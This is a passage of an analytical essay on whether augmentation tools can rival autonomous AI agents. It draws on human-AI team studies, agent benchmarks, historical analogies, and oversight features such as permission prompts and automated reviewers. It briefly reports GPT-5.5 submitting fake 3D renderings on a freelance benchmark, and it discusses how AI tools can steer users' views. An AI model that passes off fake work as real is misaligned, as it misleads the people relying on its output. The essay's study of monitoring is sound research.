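The bookkeeper could use Scientist AI to extend her judgement by asking how likely it is that the £60 was a discount, and then deciding for herself. But LawZero mainly plans to use it for scientific research and for guardrails that check other AI systems and block harmful actions. A guardrail inside an agent might block a thousand actions in a night with nobody watching. The person would be no more involved than with any other automated reviewer, although this one might be more honest.

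Conversely, an interaction model can keep the bookkeeper closely involved while relying on a background model that was rewarded for results in training. She would see the work clearly but have no guarantee about the model's motives.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Augmentation is easier to defend if a person with AI outperforms AI alone. Otherwise, keeping people involved makes the work worse as well as slower.

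For a long time the evidence on augmentation was discouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

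Across the studies, combinations of people and AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the combination with 69%. In another, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the combination with 90%.

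If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% on the birds, which would be the limit on their combined accuracy. The bird experts came close to that limit because they could usually tell when to trust the AI. The people judging reviews could not, and often overruled it when it was right.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations reduced performance on decisions and did significantly better on creative tasks, such as producing text and images, though only about a tenth of the results involved creative tasks. Most of the AI systems in these studies were far weaker than today's, so the numbers are out of date, but the reason for the pattern probably still applies.

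People working with an AI can do much worse than the AI alone. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment that gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Users left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's reply. Better interfaces might fix some of this problem, which Thinking Machines is trying to solve.

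AI assistance worked much better in breast cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sorted the scans of about 53,000 women by risk and marked suspicious areas, rather like Litt's display. Radiologists made every decision, with two reading each of the riskiest scans and one reading each of the others. In results published in 2025, they found 29% more cancers than pairs of radiologists without AI, with 44% less reading and about as many false alarms. Unlike the people with medical questions, these radiologists were trained specialists doing a narrow job with a fixed procedure.

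*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. People who developed product ideas alone with AI did about as well as pairs who worked without it. Both this experiment and the Swedish trial show that AI improves people's work, but neither tested AI by itself, so they don't show whether people improve the AI's work.

The combination therefore has the best chance on tasks where the person knows something that the AI doesn't, can recognise its mistakes, or follows a procedure that assigns each the part it does well. The disputed timber payment meets the first condition. Matching 239 routine bank lines probably meets none, and the bookkeeper would be more likely to introduce errors than remove them. The pattern in the older experiments suggests that more tasks will become like the bank lines as models improve.

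The bookkeeper can catch mistakes only while she still understands accounts. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Those who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. Being nominally in charge of the work doesn't preserve people's skill if they leave the reasoning to the tool.

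### Someone else can still run an agent

The main safety objection to all these designs is that an augmentation tool protects only the work done with it. The workshop's bookkeeper may check every payment, but that does not make a competitor's agent safer or stop a fraudster from using an agent to send the workshop fake invoices.

For accidents, the objection is only partly right. Suppose 100 firms use agents equally. If 30 switch to augmentation tools while the other 70 double their use of agents, total agent use rises by 40%. Without the switch it would have doubled, so the tools made exposure to accidents grow less than it otherwise would have.

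Building better augmentation tools doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because people who want to cause harm can still choose agents. The tools may even provide components for building those agents. Inkling 2 Mini can run on a laptop without an internet connection, and in one of the company's demonstrations it ran all 20 inhabitants of a simulated town on a single laptop. Anyone who downloads such a model can turn it into an agent, even if its maker intended it for something else.

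LawZero argues that an honest predictor could also guard other people's agents. But the safety case does not cover human misuse, and a guardrail works only if the operator installs it, which a fraudster won't do. Backing a rival design therefore cannot replace security measures and laws that apply to everyone who runs an agent.

### A tool can steer its user

A person who controls every action can also lose some control of her own judgement. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with the help of an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, though they could reject any suggestion and write their own text. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted towards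 it.

Interaction models could make this influence stronger. A model that detects the user's facial expressions and hesitations can time a suggestion for when she is most open to it. Thinking Machines says its safety work on the model focused on refusing harmful requests and staying robust through long conversations, but persuasion should also be tested separately.

Scientist AI would remove one cause of the problem, since its training does not reward it for changing anyone's mind, but whoever designs the product around it would still have influence. For example, an accounting company could show the bookkeeper honest probabilities, but only for the explanations that favour its preferred suppliers.

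One partial defence is to let people form a view before they see the AI's, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for people who oversee agents. The bookkeeper could mark what she thinks explains each odd payment before the tool shades its own matches. That would take longer, so a sensible product would do it only for disputed or unusually large payments.

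## What decides whether a rival design displaces a dominant one

An augmentation tool may work well and still turn into an agent if its makers and users keep finding reasons to let it act alone. The essayist Gwern Branwen predicted this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. He defined a tool as an AI that supplies answers and leaves every action to a person. He expected agents to win because involving a person slows the work down and an AI that can act also learns better.

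### The person as the slowest step

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If people account for a share *h* of the time a job takes, then however fast the rest becomes,

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / *h*.

If the furniture workshop's bookkeeper spends one hour of a four-hour reconciliation on her own decisions, no tool that leaves those decisions to her can make the job more than four times faster. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where a person responsible for half the delay would limit a firm to twice its present speed while its rivals got further ahead. As the AI gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so firms gain more by removing that person.

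People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people team up with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, Branwen says, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

The best current models are sometimes so slow that removing human checks gives little speed advantage. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes per task on one set of benchmarks. If a person needs five minutes to check each result, removing the check saves only a tenth of the total time.

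But that assumes one person with one agent. At those speeds, nine agents would keep the checker fully occupied, and a tenth would have to wait. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who already run several agent sessions at once. The limit on human checking therefore matters most to firms that want a lot of work done in parallel, and much less to a workshop that closes its books once a month.

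### What agents can finish alone

Removing the person helps only if the agent's unchecked work is good enough. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

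The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27 hours anywhere from 12 to 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

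The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models have improved on this task too, though, rising from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

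Results from real workplaces are lower and more uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with projections based on METR's benchmark. One projection gave September's best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's central estimate for its own work. Some of the tasks OpenAI's staff set may have been impossible, and the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic's models, but the gap is so large that these limitations may not fully explain it.

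*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on whole jobs outside research. Its 240 freelance projects, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

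Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next best models. Some of the July gain came from a second AI that inspected each deliverable like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. This gives an AI the checking that a person would otherwise do, as Branwen's argument predicts.

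AI is still a poor final judge. When the index's developers replaced their human evaluators with AI, the AI evaluators overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings of a 3D model, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model. Project length also did not predict whether agents would fail, so a buyer cannot avoid failures by delegating only short projects.

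The best agent still fails on more than half of these projects, and the index leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, where people probably contribute most. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and none met the research group's standard for employees. Branwen's argument about speed is therefore already strong where mistakes are easy to detect, and weaker where someone has to judge the result. But a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year suggests that people who back augmentation tools should not count on agents staying unreliable.

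### Learning by acting

Branwen also argues that an AI learns more when it can choose what to try. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. A system that learns only from experts also rarely sees the bad situations they avoid, so it may not learn how to handle them.

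Progress since 2024 supports him. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, finds that several measures began rising faster around the release of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, though the speed-up may be smaller where answers are hard to verify. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at roughly tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up more of developers' computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

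A developer can still put a model that learned by acting into an augmentation tool, so the product doesn't have to be an agent. Branwen also points out that an agent can match any tool by declining to act, which is true of the AI by itself but leaves out what the person using a tool knows.

Training could still make such models awkward to use as tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. The maker of an augmentation tool might then have to keep stopping the model from completing tasks by itself.

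Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow agents down, but thinks that "the pressure will always be there".

### How much of the pressure comes from policy

Some economists think governments and researchers created part of that pressure and could reduce it. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that researchers have too often judged AI by how well it imitates people, and that a machine built to imitate a worker tends to replace one. He also blamed taxes. If two companies make the same profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, both pay corporate tax but only the first generates payroll and income taxes.

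Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo tried to measure this tilt in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020). They estimated effective American tax rates of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour and, after the 2017 tax cuts, about 5% on software and equipment. Suppose a person can do a task for $100 before tax and software can do it for $115. If tax adds 28% to the cost of the person and 5% to the cost of the software, the person costs $128 and the software about $121. A company would then automate the task to save money, even though the software uses more resources.

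Equal taxes would change that decision because the two costs were close. They would not make the bookkeeper's afternoon of work competitive with an agent that needs ten minutes of the owner's time. Tax reform could therefore help augmentation tools that are almost competitive, but it cannot make up for a very large difference in speed.

In *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that the market invests too little in AI that creates new tasks for skilled people, and that public policy should correct this. Governments have some influence as large buyers in fields such as health care and education. Acemoglu has also pointed to renewable energy, where subsidies and public research helped redirect the industry's innovation.

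Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found some evidence that the direction matters. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate work rather than augment it. Critics answered that technology companies were already cutting back after a hiring boom and a rise in interest rates. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Danish records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours.

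A deeper criticism is that automation and augmentation are hard to separate. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's skill can extend another's. Satellite navigation automated the route-finding that London taxi drivers had spent years learning and let many other people drive for a living.

Autor and Neil Thompson reach a related conclusion in *Expertise* (2025), which compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work from both. The accounting clerks' remaining work required more expertise, so their pay rose while their numbers fell. The inventory clerks' remaining work required less, so their pay fell while their numbers rose. A subsidy for "augmentation" would therefore be hard to administer, because officials would have to predict what work a tool would leave for people. Paying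 for tests of how well people work with AI would avoid some of that difficulty.

### Safer reactors that few people bought

Nuclear power shows how hard it is for a rival design to win mainly on safety. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and sustain the reaction. Their fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it can melt if cooling fails.

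In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan traced the success of the light-water reactor to the US Navy. In the early 1950s, engineers were considering many designs, including some cooled by gas. The navy needed a compact reactor for submarines, so it chose light water and paid to develop it. When the American government then wanted a civilian power station quickly, the navy's design was the most advanced, and the navy's team led construction of the first large one, which opened in 1957.

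In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete light-water nuclear plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Utilities took the low prices as a sign that the technology was ready, and each order gave the manufacturers more experience. By the time other designs could compete, light water was entrenched, as in Arthur's model of lock-in. Cowan cites evidence that gas-cooled reactors might have been better, though they were never used enough to find out.

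In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. American regulators worked within the existing reactor design and required clearer control rooms, better instruments, more training and emergency plans. The industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants.

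The average American nuclear plant produced less than 60% of its potential output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s. Safety rules explain only part of the improvement, but better training and maintenance also prevented costly shutdowns, so owners had a commercial reason to continue both.

Other engineers wanted reactors that would stay safe without pumps or quick decisions. In April 1986, at an experimental reactor in Idaho cooled by liquid sodium, they disabled the automatic shutdown and stopped the main cooling pumps at full power. The core expanded as it heated, which slowed the reaction, and the reactor was not damaged. Congress ended the programme in 1994. A Swedish design that would have flooded its core with water that stopped the reaction never found a buyer, and South Africa abandoned a gas-cooled project in 2010.

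China did finish a plant with a rival reactor design. The gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay began commercial operation in December 2023, after tests in which engineers cut off the cooling and the reactors shed their heat naturally. The Chinese state backed the project and could both pay for the plant and order its construction.

A utility that chose such a reactor would need new fuel suppliers, retrained staff and a licence from regulators used to light-water reactors. In return it would avoid an accident that most utilities never experience. American law has also capped nuclear operators' liability since 1957, so the utility would not bear the full cost of an accident. Light-water manufacturers copied part of the idea too, so buyers could get some of the rival's safety without leaving the dominant design. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, has a water tank above the reactor that can keep it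 cool for three days without power or action by its operators.

### Rust and the flaws in new code

Software engineers have had more success with a rival design for preventing memory errors. The programming languages C and C++ let programmers control a computer's memory directly. This makes programs fast, but a mistake can let a program write beyond the space set aside for some data, or keep using memory after releasing it. Attackers exploit both errors to take over computers. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, a share that had barely changed in over a decade.

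Engineers had added many protections in that time. One places a secret value in memory and stops the program if an overflow has changed it. Another prevents the computer from running anything stored as data, including code an attacker has inserted. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code already in the program. The protections made attacks harder, but programmers kept making the same mistakes.

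Older languages such as Java prevent most memory errors, but they manage memory while the program runs, which makes them unsuitable for some low-level software. Rust, which Mozilla sponsored and whose first stable version appeared in 2015, does most of its checking before the program runs. Each piece of data has one owner, and the compiler rejects a program that might use the data after its owner has released it. Programmers can switch off some checks in marked sections, but most code keeps them. Rust is about as fast as C++, so it removed the main reason for accepting C++'s risk of memory errors.

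Google began moving new Android code to Rust and other memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's security flaws then, 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google was improving its protections for C++ as well, so Rust may not account for the whole decline.

Android still contained a great deal of C and C++, and Google did not try to rewrite it all. Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert explain why this worked in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024). Most flaws are in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the older ones. If flaws last *L* years on average, the share left after *t* years is roughly

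*e*^(−*t*/*L*).

Studies of large programs put *L* between about 2.5 and 4.1 years. Suppose an old C++ program has 1,000 memory flaws and its developers write all new code in Rust. After five years, between about 135 and 295 of those flaws remain, even if nobody has translated any of the old code. Rewriting the oldest code would have taken the most work for the least gain, and might have introduced new mistakes.

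Rust also made programmers' work easier. Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that Google's Rust changes spent 25% less time in code review than its C++ changes, and that engineers had to reverse the Rust changes about a quarter as often. He estimated 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in roughly five million lines, which engineers caught before release, but even several more flaws would leave Rust's rate far below that of C and C++.

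### What separated the two cases

| Condition | Inherently safe reactors | Rust in Android |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility with what already exists | Utilities need new fuel, training and licences | Rust and C++ code can call each other in the same program |
| Advantages besides safety | Few that utilities could rely on | Quicker reviews and fewer reversed changes |
| A sponsor that controls the platform | The navy backed light water, while most rivals depended on research budgets | Google decides which languages Android uses |
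| A market that rewards the benefit | Accidents are rare and the law limits liability | Google has fewer flaws to fix |

Two cases cannot show which condition matters most, especially since Rust had all four. China's reactor suggests that a powerful sponsor can get a rival built without the other three. Widespread adoption is harder, because other buyers have to want the design too.

### How augmentation tools measure up

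Of the four, compatibility favors augmentation tools the most. They can share agents' models and software connections, so the workshop could give its bookkeeper a tool without replacing its ledger. But Google's approach of converting only new code carries over less well. Old code becomes safer as people fix it, whereas an agent that reconciles the accounts makes new decisions every month and can make new mistakes each time. The workshop would have to take back some jobs it had already delegated. It could start with disputed payments if the agent makes mistakes most often there.

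Augmentation tools have fewer advantages besides safety than Rust did. Rust kept the speed of C++, but a bookkeeper who uses an augmentation tool gives up most of an agent's speed. The tool could make up for that if she made fewer errors that needed correcting, used more of what she knows and kept her skills. Nobody has yet shown those gains across ordinary office work as clearly as Google showed that its engineers reversed fewer changes with Rust. A tool maker could start by counting how many ledger entries firms later correct with each product. The case for the tool would weaken if agents' error rates fell as quickly as their Remote Labor Index scores rose.

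The lack of a sponsor may be the most serious gap. Thinking Machines can build an interaction model, but it doesn't control the office software or operating systems where most people would use one. Microsoft and Google do, but both sell agents. A more realistic sponsor would control a smaller platform. A company that sells popular accounting software could make shared work the default for disputed payments, and a hospital system could require it for diagnoses. Either could show results without first persuading the whole industry.

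Buyers have reason to pay for only part of what augmentation tools offer. The workshop might pay for a tool that helps its bookkeeper catch a £60 mistake, but it has less reason to pay to protect its suppliers, and it may not notice her declining skills for years. Software contracts also usually limit the maker's liability, much as the law does for reactor owners. If agent makers and the firms that use agents had to pay for more of the damage agents cause to others, safer products of both kinds would be easier to sell. Augmentation tools would gain most where a person's involvement could be shown to have prevented the damage.

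## How work on one strategy helps or hinders the other

A rival design could change AI agents even if it never displaces them. If a small company sells the furniture workshop's bookkeeper a good augmentation tool, the maker of the workshop's agent might improve its own product or copy the tool's best parts. It might also add a safety feature and so persuade the owner that the workshop doesn't need the tool. Someone who wants AI to stay under human direction would welcome some of these responses and regret others.

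### Whether sail improved because of steam

Economists call it the sailing ship effect when an old technology improves because a new one threatens it. The name refers to the large advances sailing ships made in the nineteenth century during their long competition with steamships. *The “sailing-ship effect” as a technological principle* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2021) defines the effect as improvement that people intentionally seek as the competitor emerges. A technology can also improve during such a competition for reasons unrelated to its rival.

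That may be what happened to sailing ships. Mendonça's *The “sailing ship effect”* (2013) reviewed the statistics and the maritime history and found that merchant sailing ships modernised before steam was an effective competitor. Kelly and Ó Gráda, in *Speed Under Sail During the Early Industrial Revolution*, used ships' logs to show that British navy and East India Company ships became considerably faster after the 1770s, too early for steam to have been the cause. The gains came at first from covering hulls with copper.

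Later statistical studies reopened the question. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, compared the average size of British merchant sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. A standard linear test found no influence in either direction. They then sorted each year's growth into five bands, from very slow to very fast, and used a model that allowed for more complicated links. In that model, past growth in steamship size helped predict growth in sailing ship size, but not the reverse. De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023), in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?*, also found statistical support for the effect in the original case of sail and steam.

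Average size is a doubtful measure of improvement, though. If a fleet has ten sailing ships of 200 tons and ten of 1,000, the average is 600. If steamships replace eight of the small ones, the average for the remaining sailing ships rises to 867, although nobody has built a better sailing ship. Damásio and Mendonça point out that new hull materials and framing methods also let builders enlarge both kinds of ship.

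It is plausible that incumbents will adopt safety features from rival designs. Makers of light-water reactors, for example, adopted some of the passive cooling that other designs had promised. But an incumbent has most reason to improve whatever is losing it customers. If a rival augmentation tool sells because firms correct fewer ledger entries afterwards, the agent's maker has a reason to reduce wrong entries, perhaps by having the agent ask about odd payments. The maker may copy only the tool's pleasant voice if that is what attracts customers. A rival with very few customers may prompt no response.

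When the effect occurs, it also makes the rival harder to sell. This hurts the company that makes the tool, but a funder who mainly wants fewer accidents could count it as a gain.

### Whether bold demands help modest ones

Contesting could also help shaping politically. If one group campaigns to keep agents out of accounting altogether, another group's request for compulsory checkpoints may sound mild. Social movement researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect could also be negative if the bolder group makes people dislike the whole movement.

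*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights with 1,116 people and one about the climate with 1,656. Each person read about two groups in the same movement. The first group had either a moderate or a radical aim and used either moderate or radical tactics, which gave four versions. The second group was moderate and had the same description in all four versions.

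In the climate experiment, the first group's radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, while its moderate aim was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years. Its radical tactics included damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones at their employees' cars, while its moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins.

| Average support for the unchanged moderate group | Other group used moderate tactics | Other group used radical tactics |
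|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |

Both differences are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each column, the one who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly about 54% of the time.

A radical aim did not significantly raise support for the moderates in either experiment, although people in the first identified with them slightly more. Contesting combines an ambitious aim with ordinary tactics, because the makers of augmentation tools write software and look for customers. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that their work will make checkpoints more popular. The radical aim also reduced support for the group that held it, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment.

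Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design may favour a positive effect, because people read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. Later experiments have had mixed results:

- **Britain and the United States:** Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, tested 485 people on a British campaign about university catering and 455 on an American campaign against fracking. Support for the moderates rose by 0.50 standard deviations in the British experiment and 0.16 in the American one, according to Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*. The American result was not statistically significant, but Kane calculates that a reliable test of an effect that small would need 615 people per group, and the experiment had about 150.
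- **France:** *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports an experiment with 8,001 people that found no benefit for moderates. More extreme protests also lowered support for climate policies, which had not happened in the 2022 experiments.
- **Austria:** In *They’re going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 people, a radical group helped the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from it.

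Outside the laboratory, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also found a link between radical climate protests and increased public support for moderate organizations, in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. Such a link is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

The French result is hard to dismiss because the sample was so large. The effect may exist only under certain conditions, and the Austrian experiment suggests that one might be that the organisation distances itself from the campaign. An organisation that both campaigned against agents and advised their makers would find that hard to do.

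### How a modest option weakens a bold one

Evidence that shaping affects contesting is easier to find than evidence of the reverse. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters. In the survey, 57% chose to ban data centres in their area when the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow data centres whose AI systems had to follow safety rules.

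The difference was larger for AI itself. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%.

Few of these voters need to have changed their minds, because someone who prefers rules to a ban, and a ban to doing nothing, would choose the ban in one question and the rules in the other. The data centre rules also included job protections such as retraining, so safety was only part of their appeal. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that many people who reject an unregulated technology would accept a regulated one.

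Adding safety features to dominant AI agents could satisfy people who would otherwise have wanted a different design. That is reasonable if the features work, but if they don't, people will have given up a safer alternative without making agents safer.

### The cigarette that tested well

Something like this happened with cigarettes. After research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, many smokers quit and manufacturers started adding filters. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), the machine-measured tar in American cigarettes fell by more than 60% over 50 years. Public health authorities encouraged the change, since less tar should have meant less cancer.

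But smokers took in far more tar than the machines measured. They were addicted to nicotine, so when a cigarette delivered less of it, they took larger and more frequent puffs, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes. The ratio of tar to nicotine in smoke is fairly fixed, so keeping up their nicotine intake also kept up the amount of tar they inhaled.

Many cigarette filters had tiny holes that let in air and diluted the smoke. The testing machines left the holes open, but smokers' lips and fingers often covered them. Manufacturers had learned that smokers abandoned brands that really delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that gave a low reading on the machine but much more nicotine to a person who puffed harder.

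*Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, shows how misleading the labels could be. One group smoked cigarettes labelled as yielding 0.1 mg of nicotine, and another smoked cigarettes averaging 1.1 mg. Going by the labels, the first group should have taken in about 9% as much nicotine as the second, but urine tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, indicated 53%.

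The National Cancer Institute concluded that the disease risks of smoking had not changed, and that most, perhaps nearly all, of the people who switched to low-tar brands did not lower their risk. Many had switched instead of quitting. In the Japanese study, smokers of the weakest cigarettes were more ready to quit. Low-tar brands may have kept some of the smokers closest to quitting from doing so, though smokers who are already preparing to quit may also choose weaker cigarettes.

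### Which oversight features resemble it

Permission prompts are the agent oversight feature most like low-tar cigarettes. A company can truthfully report that a person approved every action, much as a cigarette company could report a low tar reading. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If prompts stop the same share of dangerous actions in ordinary use, and reassured customers use agents 16% more, about as many dangerous actions will get through as without prompts.

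Extra use is much less likely to cancel the benefit of the automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of dangerous actions in tests. Code changes rose 25% among teams using auto mode. Even if dangerous actions rose by as much, about 84% fewer would get through than with prompts alone, assuming the test results hold in real work.

Another important difference is that smokers puffed harder because they were addicted to the nicotine that the filter removed, while no user craves the dangerous commands that a reviewer blocks. Even with cigarettes, changing the tobacco itself worked better than adding a filter. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* describes a six-week trial of cigarettes made with lower-nicotine tobacco. People given the lowest doses ended up smoking about 25–40% fewer cigarettes a day than those given cigarettes with normal nicotine levels.

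Quitting smoking was also clearly safer than switching brands. The safety gain from replacing an agent with an augmentation tool is less clear, because the bookkeeper makes mistakes too. A workshop that keeps its agent because of a good reviewer may therefore be giving up little safety.

The comparison fits better for problems the reviewer was never meant to catch. An owner who hears that the agent now blocks 89% of dangerous actions may stop checking the ledger, where an entry for a £60 discount that never existed would not look dangerous. A maker could test for this by giving similar firms the same agent, some with the reviewer and some without, then comparing how often they check the agent's work and how many would consider a different product.

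### When agents take in parts of their rivals

The developers of alternatives to agents are already working on parts that agents could use. LawZero was founded out of concern about AI with its own goals, but its work could make agents easier to trust. It plans to build a guardrail from its honest predictor. Iulian Serban, who directs LawZero's research and development, calls the predictor "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". LawZero is also researching ways to build agents on top of the predictor, although its published safety case does not cover them.

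The two strategies already overlap in Thinking Machines' work. The company calls autonomous interfaces "valuable", and its interaction model hands long jobs to a background model. Its research grants could increase the overlap, because one suggested topic was how people could get live updates from an agent during a long task and steer it. Thinking Machines says developers currently optimise agents to do such tasks without taking in human feedback. Another suggested topic was how AI could explain complicated results visually.

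Either could help the workshop. Suppose its agent is halfway through the bank statement, and a display shows that it is about to record the £340 payment as discounted. The bookkeeper tells it to ask the joiner who unloaded the timber, and it learns about the split boards. The agent then continues the job without making the mistake.

### Whether absorption counts as success

Most people who back augmentation tools do so because they want a person to direct the work. Although the change is strictly a failure for contesting, because the agent keeps its place, it makes more sense to ask which decisions the person makes afterward.

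| What the agent takes in | What the bookkeeper then does | Result for human direction |
|---|---|---|
| An honest predictor that blocks harmful actions | The same as before | Little change, though the agent may be safer |
| Live updates and steering | Corrects decisions as the agent makes them, if she is watching | Some gain |
| Shared work in which she settles every disputed payment | Makes the hardest decisions herself | Most of what contesting was meant to achieve |

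The predictor would count as a success for LawZero, whose main concern is AI with hidden goals. It would help much less with Thinking Machines' aim of keeping people involved in the work.

Absorption also leaves the agent's maker in control, able to switch live steering off by default or drop it when few people use it. If copying has already put the rival out of business, customers have no alternative, and the maker has less reason to keep the feature. But selling parts to agent makers could keep a small developer in business and bring its work to far more people than its own product would.

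Some safety work on agents can also be reused for augmentation tools. The bookkeeper would benefit from a saved copy of the ledger that she can restore. Tests that plant errors in an agent's work could be adapted to show whether she notices errors when she uses a tool. Some spending on shaping therefore makes a rival cheaper to build, even if nobody intends it.

### Money, researchers and public attention

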